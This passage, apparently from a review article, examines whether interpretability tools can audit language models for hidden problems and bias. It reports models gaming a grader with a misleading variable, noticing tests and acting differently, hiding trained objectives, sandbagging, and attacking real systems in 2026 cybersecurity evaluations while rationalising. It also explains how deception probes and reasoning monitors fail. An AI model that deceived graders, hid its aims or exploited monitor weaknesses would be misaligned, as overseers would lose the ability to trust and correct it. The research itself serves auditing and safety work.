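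Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. He said Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that AI would advance too quickly for either to happen in time.

The longer forecast runs to between 2030 and 2035, so it is still open. Anthropic's own results from 2026 suggest that the nearer goal is out of reach. Its best new tool found a planted aim in about one attempt in seven when the auditor had no training data. Its pre-release audits did not show how badly some Claude models would behave in cybersecurity evaluations. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts. Claude models have since taken harmful actions against real systems, and investigators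 who examined the models' activations could not determine whether the models' stated reasons were sincere.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

An auditor would need the internals less if a model's written reasoning were a reliable guide to its decisions. Some evidence is encouraging. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can judge a model by its written reasoning, and found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that current reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it. But larger models had more control, and this kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to reason in writing.

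By September that had become less certain. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's newer model Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into "unmonitorability". In a paper he co-wrote in 2025, he had asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

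Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company works hard to avoid. If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model can learn to produce acceptable reasoning without any change in what determines its answers.

In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an influence on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model did not mention. When they asked it for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Comparing the two cases establishes the influence without examining the internals. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the researchers could not reproduce it through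 Anthropic's public service.

In a training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Nothing it wrote explained why. A natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into prose, produced descriptions that referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. Such descriptions can be false, but the misleading variable was visible in the code, and the descriptions offered a reason for it.

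### Signs that a model registers a test

The argument from identical test records applies only to models that behave differently in tests, which a model can do only if something in its input indicates that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each token. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark.

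The share of such transcripts was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For some of them, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures, including 16 per cent of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations with users, the share was below 1 per cent.

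A transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so false alarms are likely. If the software that graded the descriptions mistakenly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag almost 5 per cent of transcripts. The comparison with real use guards against this because the researchers processed those transcripts in the same way. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

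Nobody can directly observe whether a model has registered that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether their measure responded to changes that should affect this. When they steered the model towards or away from a "this is a test" direction, the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell to match. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the share fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. They conclude that the measure can be used to rank evaluations but not to determine how strongly a model suspects a test. It can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample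 of a long response.

If an auditor knows that the model internally represents a quarter of her test cases as tests, she can no longer assume that her test cases are a fair sample of real ones, and the 0.1 per cent bound depends on that assumption. The model may still behave in those cases as it would in real use.

The same tool was most convincing when researchers could check its output against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

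In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. An auditor who saw only the output might suspect deceit. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone.

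### Finding a planted aim

To test whether audits can find a hidden aim, researchers need a model known to have one. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and other groups try to discover its aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known example.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. Its planted aim was to please the reward model, even where the reward model was wrong.

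*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the aim. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data. Amodei says only that several teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability.

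Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". They cite a later version of the game in which Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented study, but failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search for the incriminating documents. An outside auditor may not have the training data, and a real hidden aim may not come from any particular document.

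Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game without the training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder on general text, gave it to an AI auditor, and counted a win if the auditor discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting the errors of reward models. The auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

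In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of the model's internals that labeled this a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason for it. This is the best evidence so far that an auditor without access to the training data can discover a hidden aim from a model's internals.

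Still, the auditor failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a relevant feature. An autoencoder trained on a later layer showed individual biases but not the aim behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide her choice of layer.

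The researchers also changed the earlier game's scoring rules, which they thought gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then made no further changes. The change is reasonable, but the new win rates can't be compared with the earlier ones.

The internals sometimes helped even when the auditor had access to the training data. When the auditor could search the data from every stage of training, it still won more often with the natural language autoencoder than without it. The auditor mostly searched the later stages, although the documents about the invented study were in the first. When it had only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help.

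### A benchmark of 56 models

A single planted aim is a narrow basis for judging a method, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

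An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The researchers then gave it one additional tool at a time.

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. One had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the model write the user's next message, and reached 53.2 per cent. The third supplied the first words of the model's reply for it to continue, and reached 51.6 per cent. In each case a second language model generated a varied set of prompts. Without those varied prompts, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

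Tools that used the internals gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty hurt performance overall, with a success rate of 22.3 per cent. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false reports.

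Some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator did not use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the output-only tools raised it to 15.

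These results are evidence that an auditor can find some hidden behaviours without access to the internals. They do not refute the argument from identical test records, because each of the 56 models still showed its hidden behaviour more often than the original Llama did when the researchers set up a suitable situation. The raw-text tool also succeeded mostly on the models that had learned from documents, where continuing raw text may reproduce parts of those documents. As in the auditing game, much of the success depended on traces of the training data.

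The hardest models to audit were those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues add that one narrow behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer internal traces than an aim that develops gradually, so real cases could be even harder.

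### Probes for deception

A probe for deception would be more convenient than an investigation because it could score every response as the model produced it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built such probes. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

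AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that scores responses at random has 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores honest responses higher than deceptive ones. To use the probe, the auditor has to choose a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that score above that threshold.

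Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent is high when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe with that rate that catches 95 per cent of them raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct.

For an absence claim, the auditor cares more about how to interpret a response the probe does not flag. If the probe misses 5 per cent of deceptive responses and leaves 99 per cent of honest ones unflagged, then by Bayes' rule the lack of a flag multiplies the odds that a response is deceptive by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about one twentieth. That would be strong evidence of honesty if the probe worked as well on new cases as on the ones its makers tested.

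von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether it does. They took eight earlier kinds of probe, including three from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and applied them to models playing characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes had learned from factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. On Llama 3.3 70B, it told the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

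But in that test every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true answer followed an instruction to be helpful, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Another of the three probes fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

They then tested what the probes were responding to. In one test, the model had to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probes scored a correct answer in a different kind of bracket and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong answer as more truthful, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The remaining probe ranked wrong answers above correct ones on some of the other tests.

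In the role-play test, von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked the model to play a character who believes otherwise. Many people wouldn't call that deception. But the test with brackets avoids this problem, and most of the probes did badly on it.

The researchers also trained a new probe on examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored at least 0.97 on all of these tests with Llama. This is good evidence that better training data helps, but the researchers chose the data with these particular confusions in mind. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the role-play answers. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

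*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak detector. Its probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a detection rate that low would mean that the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 0.81 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.82, so the auditor would learn little from it.

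The agents in that experiment ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. So the signal came from text that anyone could have read. An auditor most needs a probe when the problem is not visible in the text, and existing detectors seem weakest there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the detectors in an earlier benchmark often failed to carry over from one kind of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

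### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

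Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment of the incidents. It now thinks it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An ethical judgement of the episode depends partly on what Claude believed, since an honest mistake is different from indifference to harm.

The assessment focuses mostly on Claude Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. The investigators showed separate copies of the model, piece by piece, the information it had received during the incident. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model's written reasoning during the incident clearly contained that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

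They also edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point. At one important decision, adding evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model said they were from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned its original course only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its stated doubts therefore had little effect on what it did, at least when the evidence was not conclusive.

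These experiments changed the model's input and recorded its output, so they were behavioural tests. The investigators examined the model's internals to see whether they represented anything it had not written. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), a natural language autoencoder produced descriptions of something as real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this.

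A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in similar comparison sentences.

The investigators also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether it might be causing harm. In 2,430 of its answers, it said that its actions were harmless and the environment was simulated. For 103 of these (4 per cent), the autoencoder repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was arguing in these answers that its environment was simulated, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

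Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, but regards it as a weak sign that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. In a second, unreleased model, investigators using the autoencoder found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but the question produced at most 15 of these. At a rate of 10 in 210, fewer than one of them would be expected to show a sign, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

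The clearest explanation came from a case in which investigators edited text and made little use of the internals. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When the investigators reran the model from points during the attack, it acted against the company in about 69 per cent of runs. Adding a record that confirmed the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not allowed cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The decision depended on whether the attack seemed authorised.

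Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning misled the company in July. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The internal evidence was less susceptible to this problem, but it was too weak to support a finding by itself.

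### Claims that behavioural tests can settle

Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims that a model lacks hidden properties with serious consequences. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to bound measured bias and to show that a model has a capability. A model that writes a working program once has shown that it can write that program, and studying its activations would not make this more certain. Likewise, a paired test that swaps the names on applications measures how the name affects the score, whatever computation produces it.

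Showing that a model *lacks* a capability is harder, because the model may perform below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, from 2025, in which auditors who could see only the outputs failed to identify the sandbagging models.

An auditor of a hiring system can take a random sample of applications that the system has already processed, change one detail in each, and run them again under the same configuration. These inputs are almost identical to those in real use, so the statistical bound applies to the system's actual hiring decisions. Safety testers usually lack this advantage. Someone testing for sabotage or a cyberattack can't collect a sample of real cases in advance, and waiting for them to occur could allow serious harm.

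## What have internal audits of hiring and medical decisions found?

A rule that race and gender must not affect who gets an interview is specific enough to test by swapping names on applications. Karvonen and Marks ran this test on eight language models from 2024 and 2025 and found large gaps between groups once the prompts resembled those used in real hiring. They then edited the activations of four open models, which removed most of the effect. The bias was visible from the outputs alone, but the work on activations provided a way to reduce it and some evidence about its cause.

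### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

The researchers made versions of 111 IT workers' résumés with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They prompted each model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, the shortest of which was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. With these prompts, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points, in line with earlier studies that had found such instructions effective.

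Next the researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even though the instructions against bias stayed in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

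The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those statements.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and came back when the researchers added the top-10-per-cent rule. The result of a paired test therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested. If the bookkeeper's employer rewrites its company description, the auditor should run the test again.

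Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one case, the model offered "Tamika Williams" an interview, citing transferable skills from her military IT career. The reasons it gave for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same career, included his outdated résumé format and lack of experience at modern technology companies.

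### Affine concept editing

The repair, called affine concept editing, finds the direction in the activations that separates two groups and replaces every activation's component along that direction with a constant. To find the direction for gender, Karvonen and Marks ran each model on invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions. They averaged the activations for the male versions and for the female versions, and subtracted one average from the other. After adjusting for how much each coordinate normally varies, they scaled the result to length 1. With u as this direction, the edit is

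h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here h is the original activation and h · u is its component along u. The constant b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components. Because u has length 1, the edited activation has the component

h′ · u = h · u − (h · u − b) = b

whatever the component was before. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender at every layer and every token.

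For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and averages (2, 2) for men and (5, 6) for women. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. If we leave out the adjustment for variation, u is the difference divided by its length, or (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have components of 2.8 and 7.8 along u, so b is 5.3, halfway between them.

Now suppose the bookkeeper's application produces the activation (4, 8) under her own name and (1, 4) under a man's name. The components along u are 8.8 and 3.8, and the edit moves both to 5.3:

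(4, 8) − 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.9, 5.2)

(1, 4) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.9, 5.2)

The two versions are now identical, so nothing the network computes from this activation can depend on which name she used.

Setting the component to zero would also make them identical, but would put them at (−1.28, 0.96), much further from the activations the later layers usually receive. In early trials, zeroing worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while using the midpoint did less damage.

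### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Across the four open models and all the realistic prompts, the edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked on real résumés with quite different prompts, even though the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios. They could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because the edit requires access to a model's activations.

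The edit had side effects. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed the share of candidates accepted on realistic prompts, from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent for Mistral and from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers in each group, closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average acceptance rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The actual rise was 13.5 points, so the edit must have made the model more lenient in general. An auditor who checked only the gap would miss this change.

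### Proxies and information that survives the edit

Removing names from applications doesn't remove every indication of race. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

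An output test can't determine why this gap exists, because colleges also differ in prestige and location. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though its race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the preference depended on what the model had inferred about race, though Karvonen and Marks accept that they can't completely rule out other explanations. Of their findings, this one most needed access to the model's internals.

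An edit can also leave some information about the name in the activation. In the worked example, changing the name moved the activation only along u. Suppose the man's name had also moved it by one unit at right angles to u, giving (0.2, 4.6) instead of (1, 4). The edit would turn this into (1.1, 5.8), while the version with the woman's name would still become (1.9, 5.2). The two edited activations have the same component along u, but later layers could still respond to the remaining difference.

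Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found signs that indirect cues may leave this kind of residue. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using sentences from hospital notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, while others only hinted at it by mentioning a language or country of origin. They trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence, then looked for neurons in the last four layers that push the residual stream in the probes' directions.

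The probes trained on explicit labels led to neurons associated with words such as "Asian" and "African", while those trained on hints led mostly to neurons associated with places. For white patients, these places included Russia and Moscow, because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in those sentences. The two sets of neurons only partly overlapped, so an edit based on explicit labels might miss some of the hints. The college experiment shows that this does not always happen, but an auditor would have to test each proxy separately.

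Hu and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the output. They asked the models to guess a patient's race from the indirect cues alone, and Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the effect of selected neurons and made it five times as strong. Doing this to the neurons found with explicit labels eliminated the error, and about 80 per cent of the new answers were correct. Doing it to the neurons found with indirect cues left part of the error, even though those neurons had been more active, so strong activity was a poor guide to influence on the output.

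The experiment tests whether particular neurons cause the model's answer, but suppressing them would be a bad way to repair the model. Suppressing the neurons behind the answer "Asian" would probably suppress that answer for Asian patients too. Guessing a patient's race is also a different task from choosing a treatment, so the same neurons may not affect treatment choices.

A hiring model may disadvantage Black applicants through a proxy without representing race in its activations. Suppose it prefers applicants from certain postcodes because they live near the office. If few Black people live there, the preference reduces Black applicants' chances. Editing the race direction would then have no effect, and swapping names wouldn't reveal the problem because both versions of an application have the same postcode. The auditor would have to compare outcomes between groups of real applicants,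 which requires knowing their race. Employers often don't hold such data, and Workday made a similar point about its applicants' ages.

The bookkeeper's employment gap raises the same problem. If the model marks down everyone with a gap, and more women than men have gaps, women are at a disadvantage even when changing the name makes no difference. An edit can also remove more than gender. Like a probe's direction, u can pick up any other difference between the two groups in the invented scenarios, so the edit might also erase some information about work history.

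### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for representations of race inside two small Gemma-2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model, used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and trained a probe to predict from them whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to references to African Americans. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, where 0.5 is chance.

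The researchers generated new feature labels from clinical notes because the existing labels, which came from general text, were unreliable. For example, one feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements.

The race feature responded to the words "Black" and "African American", and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. An auditor comparing outputs would have found this association only if she had thought to test for it.

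To test whether the feature could affect a decision, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the race feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger. Steering with a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger. The researchers had also asked the models to state the patient's race before answering, and after steering the models usually gave the intended race. But none of the explanations that followed included race as a reason.

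The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so turning it up may have introduced violence as well as race. Part of the increase could come from the violence, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Changing the patient's stated race in the text, without altering the activations, had much smaller effects. In tests on whether a patient's notes showed a risk of a given condition, describing the patient as African American multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 1.2 for cocaine abuse and for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and by about 1.7 for uterine fibroids. In scenarios where every patient should receive pain medication, the larger model was less inclined to recommend it for Black patients, while the smaller model was more inclined to.

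Suppressing the race feature did help with a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model made the patient Black 88 per cent of the time. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64 per cent, and suppressing the feature reduced it to 46 per cent.

Switching off race-related features, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, hardly helped in the realistic tests. The racial difference did not change in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in the other two. For uterine fibroids, it fell by 0.05 from an initial 0.51 on the log scale. Switching off features in five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

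This is the reverse of the hiring result, where the edit worked and the instructions failed. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases information about race may be spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. But they also used a different method from Karvonen and Marks, who edited a whole direction at every layer. Ahsan and Wallace switched off a handful of features, mostly at a single layer. Since neither team tried the other's method on its own task, it's unclear whether medicine is the harder case.

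### When a patient's group is relevant

In hiring, one can require that race make no difference, but medicine is less straightforward. Ahsan and Wallace deliberately did not aim for demographic parity, which requires a model to answer "yes" equally often for every group. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, so a model that estimates how many of a clinic's patients will need a scan would do worse if it ignored this difference.

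In their own test, the model answered a narrower question, whether one patient's notes contained evidence of fibroids. The patient's race does not change what her notes contain, so they counted any influence of race on the answer as an error. An ethical requirement for a medical model therefore has to specify both the question the model is answering and the attribute it must ignore.

Affine concept editing can't make this distinction by itself, because holding the component along the race direction constant removes that information for every use, proper or improper. Doing the same for gender could cause worse problems, for instance when a model has to interpret notes about a pregnancy. Hu and colleagues also argue that bias arises when a model uses information about race where it is irrelevant, not merely from having that information. To show such bias, an auditor would need to trace how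 the information affects a particular decision, which is harder than finding it in the activations.

### Warning signs in models that pass output tests

When tested by their outputs, newer models show no clear preference for white-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at large American employers. Every later model either had no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap for race or gender.

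These prompts contained a short profile and basic facts about the job but did not describe the company's culture. They were closer to Karvonen and Marks's initial bare prompts than to the ones that revealed the large gaps, so GPT-5.4-mini's clean result may not hold in an employer's system.

Many individual decisions can depend on the name even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points overall, but its answer differed between the two versions in 3,643 pairs, or about 15 per cent. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs, or 2.3 per cent. Some of these flips may reflect differences between the names other than race, but a rejection that depends on a name is still unfair to the applicant. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured after their edit are also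 differences between averages, so more individual decisions may still have depended on a name than those gaps suggest.

Internal analysis might help identify models that behave well only in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks looked for features that affected the answer in prompts where the models appeared unbiased. Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender tended to show larger gaps when the prompts became realistic. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. Their attempts to predict which instructions against bias would fail gave inconsistent results.

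In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied this more systematically in three small open models. They collected statements an expert might make, such as that they had studied a topic for years, and statements a beginner might make, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for expertise. They then asked the models work-related questions, adding a remark such as "I'm a woman", and measured how far the activation lay along that direction. They also measured the reading level of the models' answers.

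Gemma-2-2B placed white and Black users higher on expertise than Hispanic and Asian users, while reading levels hardly varied with race or gender. The expertise direction can affect hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6 per cent of the candidates, but it accepted 74.6 per cent when steered towards expertise and 24.8 per cent when steered away from it.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Fuentes and Mueller's conclusion that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. Reading level is a crude measure, because an answer can be condescending or unhelpful at any level. The steering experiment shows the effect of a large, deliberate change inside the model, but it does not show that the much smaller differences between groups ever changed a decision. The evidence on race and gender is also uncertain, because the main chart's caption reports no significant differences between those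 groups without specifying whether this refers to the internal scores or the reading levels. An auditor could use findings like Fuentes and Mueller's to decide where to run more realistic paired tests.

All these internal studies used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Anthropic can examine the internals of a frontier model, but its interpretability team has other priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and investigating the causes of incidents. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If hiring models develop similarly, their written reasoning could become even less useful to auditors than it was in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

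### Monitoring at Barclays

Such methods have an obvious use in banks, which must be able to justify their lending decisions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes a small demonstration by two analysts at Barclays. They wrote biased sentences about loan applicants and noted which features in a Gemma model responded strongly. They then calculated what share of the features active on a new text belonged to this group, and flagged the text if the share was too high. A sentence calling a loan high-risk because the applicant was a single mother with an irregular income scored 0.41, while one that mentioned only income and debt scored 0.25.

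The reported results cover only five sentences, and any attentive reader would have spotted the three biased ones. The method detects biased language in a file, so it would miss a model that penalised women when the file contained no such language.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), covers AI agents, which can take actions such as placing a trade or sending a message to a client. Before each action, one probe estimates whether the agent needs an outside tool, and another estimates whether the action carries a low, medium or high risk. The goal is to stop risky actions or send them to a person for review.

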